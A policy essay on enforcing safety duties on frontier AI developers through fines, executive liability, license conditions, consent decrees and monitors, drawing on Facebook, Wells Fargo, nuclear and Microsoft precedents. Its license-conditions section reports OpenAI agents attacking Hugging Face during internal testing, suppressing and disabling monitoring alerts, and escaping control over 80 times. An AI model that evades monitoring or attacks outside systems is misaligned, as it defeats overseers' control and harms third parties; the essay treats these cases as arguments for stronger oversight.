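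A planned share offering temporarily gives the regulator more leverage. The company has to describe its legal troubles to buyers, as Anthropic did in October, and wants to settle them before it prices the shares. A regulator could use the months before the offering to obtain an early promise of outside testing. It could also make a bad bargain, because a company in a hurry will pay a lot to settle every question about its conduct.

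### What the Facebook penalty changed

Facebook's $5 billion penalty is a good test because the company had already settled a case with the FTC. The resulting 2012 order barred it from misleading users about who received their data. The FTC (2019) alleged that Facebook started breaking the order within months. Apps could collect information about a user's friends even when those friends had chosen the strictest privacy settings, and Facebook did not fully stop this until at least June 2018. The penalty it accepted in July 2019 was almost 20 times the largest any regulator had previously imposed over privacy or data security.

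The sum equaled 9 percent of Facebook's 2018 revenue and about 23 percent of its profit, according to The National Interest. The same share of the hypothetical developer's revenue would be $1.8 billion, three times the EU's maximum for general-purpose models. Yet Facebook's share price rose when news of the penalty leaked, according to MIT Technology Review's *Forget the fine, we should have taken Facebook to court*. Investors had probably feared something worse. *The Washington Post* reported that the FTC had considered fining Facebook tens of billions of dollars and holding its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, more directly liable, but settled for less after the company resisted. Facebook's annual revenue was almost 200 times the agency's budget, according to Common Dreams (2019), which relayed the *Post*'s report.

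The commissioners approved the settlement by three votes to two. Agency officials said they had obtained more than a court would have awarded. Commissioner Rohit Chopra argued in a dissent published by the privacy group EPIC (2019) that $5 billion was less than Facebook's potential liability, given what it had gained. He said its illegal data practices had helped it dominate digital advertising, and that the settlement left its financial incentives unchanged.

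In May 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of failing to comply fully with the new order that came with the penalty. According to Appel (2023), an independent assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in Meta's privacy program, and app developers allegedly had access to private data as late as mid-2020, about a year after Facebook agreed to pay. In its formal response, Meta described technical errors and a coding oversight that it had disclosed itself. The allegations remained untested in April 2026, when Meta was still asking a federal court to stop the FTC from reopening the case, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt* (2026).

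The penalty therefore looks like a weak deterrent, although the evidence is incomplete. If Meta is right that the failures were mistakes, nobody weighed the penalty for breaking the order, and a bigger fine would not have helped, because fines deter deliberate violations much more than careless ones. Meta's willingness to report its own mistakes may be an improvement. But the order required it to document and report certain data incidents, so the $5 billion fine may have contributed little to that change.

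A study described in Bangor University's *Stricter oversight needed as financial misconduct drives risk-taking in banking* (2025) linked enforcement actions and class-action lawsuits against US banks to more risk-taking, particularly at banks that faced several actions. Yurtsev Uymaz, one of the researchers, saw no sign of deterrence. Reckless banks attract more enforcement in the first place, so this correlation does not prove that penalties make banks take more risks.

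Fines can still affect executives indirectly. *Bank Misconduct, Board Diversity and CEO Turnover* (Casu, Gallo and colleagues, 2023) examined misconduct fines that US regulators imposed on listed European banks between 2009 and 2018, and found that chief executives were more likely to lose their jobs afterwards. This effect requires a board able to dismiss the chief executive. In the study Bangor described, larger and more independent boards often restrained risk-taking, but much less so where the chief executive held extensive power. Public Citizen (2019), a consumer group, argued that Facebook was so dominated by its founder that only personal liability would get the company's attention.

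### How sanctions reach an executive

Chopra believed that Facebook was more worried about Zuckerberg's personal exposure than about the money. He said the company was willing to pay more to keep Zuckerberg's testimony out of the investigation, according to KQED's *Federal Trade Commission Cannot Find Truth Behind Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg*. If so, shareholders paid to protect Zuckerberg, who controlled the company. The settlement also released him and the directors from claims that they had violated the 2012 order (Los Angeles Times, 2019).

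Zuckerberg did accept one personal duty, which is to certify to the FTC every quarter that the company is following its privacy program and every year that it is complying with the whole order. The company's compliance officers certify separately, and anyone who signs a false certification risks civil and criminal penalties. Such a duty makes it difficult for a chief executive to claim later that nobody told him about a violation, though it does not punish past conduct.

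Other personal sanctions punish conduct directly. A regulator can fine an executive or bar him from the industry, as American banking regulators do with prohibition orders. It can also require companies to make bonuses recoverable. British rules require banks to hold back part of a senior employee's variable pay for several years. Banks can cancel that pay before it is paid out (malus) or demand it back afterwards (clawback). Prosecutors can bring criminal charges, but they must prove the case beyond reasonable doubt, which usually includes showing what the executive knew or intended.

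### The Wells Fargo cases

American regulators tried almost all of these sanctions against Wells Fargo executives. Branch employees under pressure to meet sales goals had opened accounts in customers' names without permission, and over five years the bank fired 5,300 people for sales misconduct. In September 2016 it paid $190 million in penalties. The Federal Reserve later limited the bank's growth (see below). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, pursued 11 individuals.

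Eight of them settled for a total of about $43 million. John Stumpf, the former chief executive, paid $17.5 million and accepted a ban from banking. The rest of the effort went badly, as the table shows. It lists the penalties the OCC (2020) first sought, the final decisions the OCC (2025) announced five years later, and how each case ended.

| Executive | Sought in January 2020 | Ordered in January 2025 | Outcome |
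|---|---|---|---|
| Carrie Tolstedt, head of the retail bank | $25 million and a ban | Settled earlier | Ban, and a criminal conviction |
| James Strother, general counsel | $5 million | Settled earlier | $3.5 million |
| Claudia Russ Anderson, retail bank's risk officer | $5 million and a ban | $10 million and a ban | No fine and no ban |
| David Julian, chief auditor | $2 million | $7 million | $100,000 |
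| Paul McLinko, executive audit director | $500,000 | $1.5 million | $50,000 |

Russ Anderson's case ended in November 2025, more than nine years after Wells Fargo's penalty. She may work at a bank again if she shows that bank's president or chief executive her settlement with the OCC. According to American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*, Wells Fargo's insurance paid for her legal defense and that of the two auditors, which probably cost tens of millions of dollars and perhaps more than $100 million. Clawback worked better in her case, since the OCC says it took back millions of dollars of her pay.

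The OCC had tried the cases before an administrative law judge, who hears an agency's charges under looser rules than a court's. The defense called this unfair, and the cases collapsed after the executives appealed to federal courts. The judge, Chris McNeil, who has since retired, speculated that the OCC settled cheaply because it did not expect the federal courts to support it. The FRONTIER Act would send its penalties to ordinary courts from the start, which would slow the first ruling but make it more likely to stand.

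The last three people the OCC pursued were a risk officer and two auditors, whose job was to catch misconduct that others had encouraged. The OCC's findings went beyond a failure to notice it, although the cases can look like scapegoating. The OCC (2025) concluded that Russ Anderson, the risk officer, had given examiners false or misleading information in 2015 and had repeatedly played down the problem. She allegedly told them that nobody lost a job for missing sales goals. She denies the allegations, and her appeal ended before the court ruled on them. An AI developer's head of safety who assures a regulator that the tests went well could face a similar accusation, while a chief executive who gave no assurances might not.

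### Britain's named managers

Britain has tried to decide who is responsible in financial firms before anything goes wrong. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had avoided blame by pleading ignorance or "hiding behind collective decision-making". It proposed what became the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and later covered insurers and most other financial firms.

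Senior managers need a regulator's approval before they take up their posts. Each has a written statement of responsibilities and must take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business under control. Other employees who could do serious damage need an annual certificate of fitness from their employer. Companies must also collect references covering the previous six years, so that people cannot escape a poor record by changing jobs.

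The approval process and the written statements let a regulator identify the person responsible for a problem. Sam Woods, then head of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, said in 2018 that his staff would ask "which senior manager is on the hook" for each of their priorities. About 70 percent of PRA supervisors later told the agency that the regime had helped them hold individuals to account.

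Companies seemed to like the regime too. In PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), 94 percent of the senior managers who answered a survey, and 96 percent of firms, reported that it had improved behavior. The PRA admitted that a regulator should be cautious when it surveys the companies it regulates, and Reid's *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* adds that the sample covered less than a tenth of the firms concerned. An independent survey of bank employees provides somewhat better evidence. In 2016, 58 percent agreed that their leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. By 2019, 66 percent agreed, though the survey does not show that the regime caused the change.

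The regime has led to few punishments. The PRA had opened investigations into 26 people since January 2016, and the cases it had finished mostly concerned conduct under the rules the regime replaced. Firms must tell the PRA when they discipline someone for breaking its conduct rules, but in about four and a half years they reported 16 such cases among roughly 7,850 senior roles. Firms cut the bonuses of responsible individuals after nearly 400 damaging events between 2014 and 2018, but the PRA could not show that the regime had made such cuts larger or more frequent, because its pay rules were older than the regime.

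In April 2026, after ten years' experience, the UK government decided to keep senior managers accountable but remove the certification system from statute. According to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the aim is to halve the regime's regulatory burden without weakening individual accountability. Large firms had complained of thousands of yearly assessments, and several called the certificate a formality. An AI law could avoid this problem by leaving out certificates. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a regulator would need to approve perhaps a few dozen people.

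### An order that follows the executive

Britain's regime for senior managers in finance stops applying to managers who leave the industry. By contrast, the FTC's settlement with Drizly, an online alcohol marketplace, and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas, also binds Rellas at future companies. Hackers stole information about 2.5 million Drizly customers in 2020. Drizly and Rellas had learned of security problems two years earlier and, according to the agency, failed to fix them. The settlement requires Rellas to set up a security program at any future company that collects information from more than 25,000 people if he is its majority owner, its chief executive or a senior officer responsible for security. This requirement lasts ten years, according to JD Supra.

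Christine Wilson, a Republican commissioner, supported the case against the company but not the one against Rellas. She pointed out that the FTC can obtain an order against an individual who took part in the deception or merely had the authority to control it (Wilson 2022, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson*). That test would cover the chief executive of almost any company the FTC investigates. The FTC accused Rellas only of failing to hire a senior person to run security. Wilson thought companies were better placed than regulators to decide what needs a chief executive's attention. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, and Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya replied that running a large company "is not an excuse to subordinate legal duties" (Khan and Bedoya, *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan Joined By Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya*).

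Khan and Bedoya have the better argument where the danger is grave, because deciding whether to pay for safety is a chief executive's job. But Wilson noticed that the order does not say what happens if the board or owners of the executive's next company refuse to pay for the program. A version for AI would need to let the executive meet the duty by reporting the refusal to the regulator and declining to approve the release.

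The approach suits AI because founders and senior researchers often leave one developer to start another. A license condition would stay with the old company, but an order like Drizly's would require the hypothetical developer's former chief executive to run the safety tests at the new one. Such an order is also milder than a ban, which would keep scarce technical knowledge out of the industry.

### Whom to punish

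A fine on the company works best when the shareholders can and will discipline the managers. At several frontier developers they may not be able to, because a founder, a parent company or a small group of investors holds most of the power. Rebecca Slaughter, the other commissioner who opposed the Facebook settlement, argued that executives at large companies who control the decision to break the law should be held accountable, as executives at small companies are. The National Law Review also quotes her view that naming one executive can deter others in the market.

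Personal fines, however, mean little to a very rich founder. A founder who owns a tenth of a $400 billion company has a $40 billion stake, and Stumpf's $17.5 million fine would be about 0.04 percent of it. The EU's maximum fine on the company would cost him $60 million through his shares. He would probably care more about a ban, which would take away his job. But he could still appoint his successor if he kept his shareholder votes, so a serious ban would have to cover those too. For a salaried executive with no such stake, a fine of a few million dollars or the loss of several years' bonuses might be enough of a deterrent.

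Personal fines are weaker still if the company or its insurer pays them, and a statute can and should forbid this. The ban should not cover legal costs, because an executive who cannot afford lawyers cannot contest a mistaken charge. But unlimited insurance for those costs lets wealthy defendants outlast the regulator, as the Wells Fargo cases suggest. A reasonable compromise would be to cap insured legal costs, except for anyone a court clears.

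Safety staff are easier to blame than executives because they write the test reports and sign the forms, while the executive who refused to delay the launch may have said so only in a meeting. If the law punishes whoever is nearest to the failure, good people will avoid safety jobs. Responsibility should therefore go to those who can stop a release. The Facebook order is a useful model because the compliance officers and the chief executive certify independently, and only the board's privacy committee can remove the officers. An AI safety chief with similar protection could refuse to sign without being fired by the person who wanted the signature.

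Personal liability may also discourage people from reporting problems. The low British figures could mean that senior bankers rarely misbehave, but firms may also hesitate to report a colleague when doing so can damage a career. The PRA found firms nervous about hiring anyone with an adverse comment in a reference. This is the most serious objection for frontier AI, because a regulator depends on engineers to tell it about near misses. Punishing executives only for what they knew would make the problem worse, since they could escape liability by avoiding being told. The British duty to take reasonable steps partly solves this, because an executive who never asked about the tests would have breached it. The law would also have to protect executives who ask, find a failure and report it.

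### Executives under AI laws

Current AI rules rarely penalize individuals. The EU's fines for general-purpose models and the penalties in the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws apply to developers. The only criminal provision that Trahan's office mentions in the FRONTIER Act covers willful violations of its emergency orders. An executive who approved a release without the promised tests would therefore probably go unpunished under the bill, while the company would pay the daily penalty.

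ARI proposes that each developer name an officer responsible for maintaining and carrying out its safety framework. It does not explain what would happen to that officer after a failure, or whether the officer could block a release. Without that power, the officer would be blamed for other people's decisions. The proposal handles honesty better, since it would not penalize developers for truthful disclosures and would protect those that corrected their own filing errors in good faith.

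Older laws reach further and can apply to individual executives. In a deception case, the FTC could name a developer's chief executive under the test that Wilson criticized, and Florida has already named Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in a lawsuit covered in a later section. To make an individual pay money, however, the FTC has to show more than the person's authority, such as actual knowledge of the deception or deliberate avoidance of the truth.

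A frontier AI law could make that proof much easier by requiring the chief executive and the safety officer each to certify, before every release, that the company had run its promised tests. The hypothetical developer's chief executive would have had to delay the launch, admit the testing gap or sign a false statement. Prosecutors can prove a lie more easily than a reckless judgment about risk. Tolstedt, the only Wells Fargo executive to face criminal charges over the accounts, pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination and received probation that included six months of home confinement.

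## Tightening license conditions

Besides punishing a past breach with a fine or ban, a regulator can add conditions to a developer's license, such as a duty to test its next model properly. Frontier AI developers don't hold licenses yet, so the best working example is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has added duties to reactor licenses for decades.

### How the nuclear regulator adds a duty

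The Atomic Energy Act keeps the terms of every reactor license open to change and lets the NRC issue orders to protect health and safety, so an operator has no right to keep its original terms. An AI licensing law would need a similar clause, or the first new condition would probably lead to a lawsuit over whether the regulator could change the terms.

Ordinary changes to a license are amendments, which the operator usually applies for, for example to run a reactor at higher power. The NRC publishes a notice of the application so that people the change would affect can comment or ask for a hearing. After a violation, the NRC can instead impose a change by order. The order must state the violation or hazard that prompted it, the new requirement, and the deadline, usually a few weeks away, for the operator to answer or request a hearing. It can take effect immediately if the NRC finds that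 safety requires it or that the violation was willful.

In a confirmatory order, the operator agrees to the terms, often in mediation, and gives up its right to a hearing. Breaking the order is itself a violation, unlike breaking a promise recorded in the confirmatory action letters described earlier. Orders also commonly name an official who may relax or withdraw a condition if the operator shows good cause.

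Before adding a requirement to a plant that already follows the rules, NRC staff generally have to show that it would make the plant substantially safer and is worth the cost. They can skip the cost comparison if the plant needs the change to be adequately safe or to meet its existing duties. An AI regulator could make the same distinction. The hypothetical developer broke a testing rule, so requiring an outsider to run its tests only restores compliance. Imposing the same condition on a competitor that has followed the rules should require evidence that it is worth the cost.

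### The Millstone order

In the early 1990s, engineers at the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut complained that its operator, Northeast Utilities, was moving hot fuel out of a reactor sooner than its safety analysis allowed. Some employees who raised safety concerns faced retaliation, and in 1993 the NRC fined the company $100,000 for harassing one of them. The fine changed little. By the spring of 1996 all three reactors had shut down, and that autumn an NRC review group concluded that management had handled employees' concerns badly for years.

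On 24 October 1996 the NRC ordered the company to submit a plan for resolving safety concerns and protecting the people who raised them. The company also had to hire an outside organization, approved by the agency, to oversee the plan. The oversight would last until the company had shown through its performance that it had corrected the problems that led to the order.

That test was too vague to apply without more detail, so in practice it came down to four questions: whether workers were willing to raise concerns, whether managers resolved them, whether a separate program for confidential complaints worked, and whether managers recognized and dealt with retaliation. The overseer, Little Harbor Consultants, interviewed employees and reported on their answers. One reactor restarted in mid-1998 while the order was still in force, which let the NRC see whether the improvement lasted. The agency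 closed the order in early 1999.

The Millstone order is a good model for drafting a condition but weaker evidence that a condition works by itself. The company could not restart a reactor without the commissioners' approval, so every month of delay cost it revenue, and in 1997 the agency also proposed a $2.1 million fine, its largest up to then. The order took more than two years to close, and a frontier developer might release several generations of models in that time. An AI regulator would need shorter deadlines and would benefit from tying the condition to something the developer wants, such as permission for its next release.

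### Four conditions for a frontier developer

If the regulator adds four conditions to the hypothetical developer's license after the skipped tests, an outsider must be able to tell whether the developer has met each one.

| Condition | Draft wording | What would reveal a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before internal deployment | The developer must not connect a covered model to its own code, its staff's tools or any live network until a tester approved by the regulator has had 15 working days with the model and has sent the regulator a report. | An access log that shows use before the date of the report |
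| Security of model weights | Within 180 days, the developer must keep the weights of every covered model only on systems that an accredited assessor has certified to level 3 of the RAND Corporation's 2024 scale. It must allow unannounced tests of those systems. | A missing certificate, a failed test, or a copy of the weights on a system without a certificate |
| Resident inspectors | The developer must give two inspectors employed by the regulator access to its offices, test logs, incident reports and release meetings, and must answer their written questions within two working days. | The inspectors' own record of refusals and late answers |
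| Monthly reports on the largest training runs | The developer must notify the regulator before starting any training run expected to exceed 10^26 operations. By the fifth working day of each month, it must report the location, computing power used and latest safety results of each such run. | Usage records from the data center that do not match the reports |

The testing condition has to cover internal tests as well as deployment, because the attack on Hugging Face began during an internal test. The developer must also keep the access logs where its own agents cannot change them. OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

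The draft requires a report but does not require the model to pass the tests. Smith wanted developers to show that a model behaves safely before they could release it, but he also said the science of evaluating AI was in its infancy. Until the tests improve, the regulator could use the report to decide whether to object, and it would have to give its reasons.

The security condition names a published standard because a developer could dispute what "reasonable" care of model weights requires. RAND designed level 3 of its five-level scale to withstand criminal gangs and insiders, and level 4 to withstand most attacks by the best state hackers. A regulator worried about foreign governments would therefore have to require more than this draft does. A careful thief may leave no trace, so the condition requires tests of the defenses whether or not a theft has been detected.

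The idea of resident inspectors comes from the NRC, which has usually stationed at least two at each nuclear plant and rotated them out after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the operator. An AI developer's work is spread over cloud data centers and internal chat channels, so access to its logs would matter more than an on-site office.

OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in suggests what an inspector might catch. On 27 June, OpenAI staff linked suspicious agent activity to the cyber test but advised that it did not need to be stopped. Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the tests resumed on 7 July, days before the attack. An inspector reading the staff messages could have asked why the tests were continuing, but might have missed the messages' significance, as OpenAI's staff did.

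How often a developer should file training reports depends on how fast it can train. If 100,000 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the cluster performs 4 × 10^19 a second and reaches 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A cluster ten times as fast would need about three days, so a whole run could take place between two monthly reports, which is why the draft also requires advance notice. The regulator could detect a false report fairly easily when the developer rents its chips, because the company renting them out has its own usage records. Detection would be harder at a company that owns its data centers, where the regulator might need to check electricity use.

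President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act to require ongoing reports from frontier developers on large training runs, the security of model weights and safety test results. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* notes that officials had previously used this power mostly for one-off surveys of an industry. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which is a good reason to put such a duty in a statute or a license.

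### Conditions in the licensing proposals

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024), proposed by Senator Mitt Romney and four other senators, would have set up something close to a licensing system. It would have created a review office in the Commerce Department for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have had to evaluate each model with the office's own test for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks, submit the results and follow federal security standards for model weights. The office could then have reviewed the model for up to 90 days and prohibited its release if the developer had not reduced those risks enough. Violations would have carried fines of up to $1 million a day, and knowingly releasing a prohibited model could have led to ten years in prison.

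The bill was less useful as a model for conditions. It gave the office an express power to prohibit a release but none to approve one with conditions, although the office had to explain a refusal and the developer could fix the problem and ask for another review. It defined deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody, so it would not have covered internal use. It barred the release of models the office had already prohibited, but it did not expressly require developers to wait for a review to finish, and it left timelines to later regulations. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee on 19 December 2024, and it died when that Congress ended two weeks later.

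Without a new statute, the government could attach conditions only indirectly. LawAI concludes that existing powers do not amount to a licensing system, but that officials could write safety terms into federal funding contracts or reserve scarce AI chips for companies that met the government's requirements. It considers the chip idea unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely.

OpenAI proposed on 30 November that companies should have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold of AI capability, according to the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and focusing the first one on whether people can still monitor the models. Perplexity is easy to measure, but it is a poor license condition by itself because it doesn't show whether a model would attack a computer network.

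### California's agreement with OpenAI

The closest thing to license conditions on a frontier developer came from charity law. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and in 2025 the company wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in the state and could have opposed the change. He agreed not to object in return for the commitments in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which both sides signed that October.

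The agreement's safety terms mainly cover who decides and what they may consider. The corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions. The nonprofit's safety committee has a right of approval over these decisions and can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair cannot sit on the corporation's board. OpenAI must also publish a yearly report on its mission, make senior staff available to the attorney general every quarter and give 21 days' notice before certain changes of control.

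Only California's attorney general and OpenAI are parties to the agreement, and they must take disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court. The agreement contains no fines, so after a breach the parties would probably argue over what the court should order. Delaware's attorney general obtained similar conditions, including a requirement that at least two directors serve only on the nonprofit's board (Delaware News, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

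When Bonta announced the deal, he said its concessions would ensure that OpenAI prioritized safety. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, later gave the best evidence for that view. He testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested delays to two model releases, had caused other delays by asking for more data, and had met no resistance.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and AI policy advocates, checked 20 of OpenAI's commitments in September. Most of the relevant records are private, so it could confirm compliance with only five and presumed it for eight more. It listed three as potentially broken, including the duty to consider only the mission. The campaign also found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the corporation, so a few part-time directors may be doing that work alone.

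On 9 September, six weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as the second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. The *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics for the deal's first anniversary, called this the bare minimum because the other nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the corporation's board. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares the structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and argues that all three companies put money ahead of mission when the two conflict. If Lévesque is right, conditions on board membership are a weak way to make models safer.

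On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in the same San Francisco court over the Hugging Face attack, under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. He asked for civil penalties, which the agreement does not provide for. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and then refused to give details of all the incidents. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively and that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has.

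The agreement promised Bonta's office quarterly meetings and timely information but gave it no general right to inspect OpenAI's records. A resident inspector, or even a duty to report every escape within a few days, would have been more useful than the meetings.

### How conditions go wrong

A vague duty is hard to enforce. Nobody outside a boardroom can tell whether directors thought about shareholders when they approved a test, so a breach of the mission-only rule is almost impossible to prove. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, in its dispute with The Midas Project over GPT-5.3-Codex, relied on a clarification of its own framework that it had published with the model. The regulator should therefore write the definitions, and any change to them should need its consent before the next release.

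Developers can also produce paperwork instead of improving safety. OpenAI published a new framework in May 2026 to comply with California's law and the EU's code of practice. According to Not For Private Gain, it is narrower than the company's older framework, applies largely to models released outside the company and makes outside input optional. It would have satisfied a license condition that merely required a framework. Conditions that require an event, such as a completed test or a surprise inspection, are harder to satisfy on paper, though a developer can still choose an undemanding tester unless the regulator has to approve the choice.

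Some conditions outlast their purpose because nobody is required to lift them. The California agreement has no end date, and OpenAI can be released from its terms only if the attorney general consents in writing. That arrangement suits a lasting duty to a charity better than a technical condition such as a fixed compute threshold, which will cover more and more models that are far behind the frontier. But a condition that expired automatically would encourage a developer to wait it out. The regulator could instead set a review date and keep the condition in force until it decided, with a limit of perhaps 60 days for the decision.

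A negotiated condition may favor the larger side, and the California agreement shows signs of this. It opens with several paragraphs about the jobs and growth OpenAI brings to the state, and its first commitment is to keep the company's headquarters there. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that AI investment, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, has since helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. A coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits wanted the state to make OpenAI transfer its assets to an independent charity, but the state did not do so.

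Bonta did win real concessions, however. OpenAI's original plan would have left the nonprofit with no explicit role in AI safety, and even Not For Private Gain credited the final version with substantial improvements. But much of his leverage came from his power to oppose the restructuring, which he gave up when he signed. A licensing regulator would keep its leverage, because the developer would need its approval again for the next model. The regulator could also publish a draft of each condition and let rivals, customers and the developer's own engineers comment before signing. The engineers would probably spot an unworkable test or a convenient loophole long before the regulator's lawyers did.

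## Consent decrees and independent monitors

A consent decree can impose the same duties as a license condition through an ordinary lawsuit, and ten American states are now suing OpenAI. A developer that broke a decree would be violating a court order, whereas a breach of California's 2025 agreement with OpenAI would only lead to new litigation.

### From lawsuit to court order

If a state sues the hypothetical developer, alleging that it falsely told customers it had tested its new model, the two sides can agree on terms before trial, such as outside testing before each release, and ask the judge to enter them as an order. The judge checks that the terms are lawful and reasonable. In federal antitrust cases, the Justice Department must also publish the proposal, allow 60 days for comments and respond to them. Once the judge signs the settlement, it becomes a court order, usually without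 the developer admitting fault.

Companies agree to consent decrees because a trial is expensive and would make their internal messages public. In antitrust, private plaintiffs can use the government's victory at trial as evidence in their own suits, but they cannot use an early consent decree that way. OpenAI has another reason to settle because it is preparing for a public listing, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026).

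A consent decree saves the government time and can sometimes get it more than it would have won in court. In a 1986 case about promotions in Cleveland's fire department, the Supreme Court held that a decree may provide broader relief than the court could have ordered after a trial. This matters for AI because few statutes would let a judge order outside testing of a model. But no court decides whether the law covered the conduct, and the decree does not stop the company's competitors from doing the same thing.

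If the developer skips its tests again, the state can ask the same judge to hold it in contempt. The state has to show by clear and convincing evidence that the company disobeyed a clear order, but it does not have to prove again that consumer law covers AI testing. The judge can impose a daily fine until the company complies, order the company to compensate victims, or jail an executive who refuses to obey. No statute has to set the amount of the fine in advance. A fine of $5 million a day that doubled every week would cost the developer $245 million in three weeks.

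Courts also face limits in using contempt to enforce a decree. In 1994 the Supreme Court threw out $52 million in contempt fines against a miners' union because a judge had imposed them, without a jury trial, to punish past breaches of a detailed code of conduct. A fine that the company can stop by complying is more likely to be upheld. Judges also hesitate to punish a breach of a vague order, so careful drafting matters as much for a decree as for a license condition.

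Agencies can get a similar result with a consent order, which doesn't need a judge's signature. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can seek a civil penalty for each violation of a consent order. Facebook paid no penalty when it settled with the FTC in 2012, but it paid $5 billion after the agency accused it of violating that settlement.

### Monitors and auditors

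A decree often needs someone to check compliance. People use the word "monitor" loosely, and the differences affect how much the monitor can do.

| Type | Who chooses | Who gets the reports | If the company obstructs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court-appointed monitor | The judge, often from names the parties suggest | The judge and the parties | The judge can hold it in contempt |
| Monitor agreed with prosecutors | Usually the company proposes and prosecutors approve | Prosecutors and the company | Prosecutors can extend the agreement or revive the charges |
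| Auditor the company hires | The company, sometimes with an agency's approval | The company, and the agency if an order requires it | The auditor can complain or resign, unless an order gives it more protection |

Boeing's case shows what can happen without a monitor. In 2021 the company agreed to pay $2.5 billion to resolve a charge that it had deceived regulators about the 737 MAX. Prosecutors deferred the charge for three years and let Boeing report on its own compliance. In January 2024, two days before that period ended, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, and the Justice Department later concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement.

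The Justice Department and Boeing negotiated a guilty plea that included a monitor. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected it in December 2024, partly because it gave the court too small a role in choosing and supervising the monitor. In the 2025 settlement that replaced the plea deal, Boeing agreed to hire an independent consultant, a weaker check than the monitor.

### Facebook's two orders

The FTC's 2012 order barred Facebook from misleading users and required it to get their consent before sharing their data more widely than their settings allowed. It also required an outside assessment of Facebook's privacy program every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC as the assessor, subject to the FTC's approval, and paid for the assessments.

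PwC's report covering the two years to February 2017 found that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. A year later, the public learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on as many as 87 million users through an app. The privacy lawyer Megan Gray pointed out in 2018 that the FTC's orders required "assessments", which are looser than audits and can rest largely on what management tells the assessor.

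Facebook's 2019 replacement order with the FTC, which a court approved in 2020, runs for another 20 years. It requires an independent assessor to gather its own evidence and not rely mainly on management's claims. The assessor reports every quarter to a board committee that Facebook's management does not control. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor. Facebook must also report incidents that affect 500 or more users.

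The new assessor reported the gaps that the FTC cited against Meta in 2023, so the second order at least produced more candid reports than the first. It is less clear whether it made Facebook's users safer. The dispute that followed was over whether the FTC could reopen the order on its own or needed the court, so an AI decree should specify who can change it and how.

### The committee inside Microsoft

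The closest precedent for inspecting an AI developer is the technical committee in the Microsoft antitrust settlement. The 2002 decree barred Microsoft from retaliating against computer makers that promoted rival software and required it to disclose the technical details that other companies' programs needed to work with Windows.

The committee that monitored Microsoft had three experts in software design. The government chose one, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. Members could not have worked for Microsoft or a competitor in the year before they joined, or work for either for two years after they left. They had offices on Microsoft's campus, could read its source code and interview its staff, and hired their own engineers, all at Microsoft's expense.

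Engineers working for the technical committee that monitored Microsoft's antitrust consent decree tested whether the documentation Microsoft had to write for competitors was accurate enough to build software from. They found so many problems that in 2006 Microsoft agreed to start much of the work again. Several hundred people at Microsoft eventually worked on the documentation. The decree was supposed to last five years, but extensions kept it in force until May 2011.

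The committee was good at finding defects, but it is much harder to say whether the decree restored competition. The Justice Department credited the decree with protecting rival software. Browsers such as Firefox and Chrome did gain ground, but so did smartphones, which had little to do with the decree.

Nobody could use the committee's findings as evidence in an enforcement case, and its members could not testify. This probably made engineers more willing to talk, but if the committee found a breach, government lawyers had to prove it from other evidence. An AI decree could protect what staff say in interviews while allowing logs and test results into court.

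### Apple's fight with its monitor

After a trial in 2013, Judge Denise Cote found that Apple had conspired with publishers to raise the price of e-books. Without Apple's consent, she appointed Michael Bromwich, a former Justice Department inspector general, to review the company's antitrust policies and training for two years.

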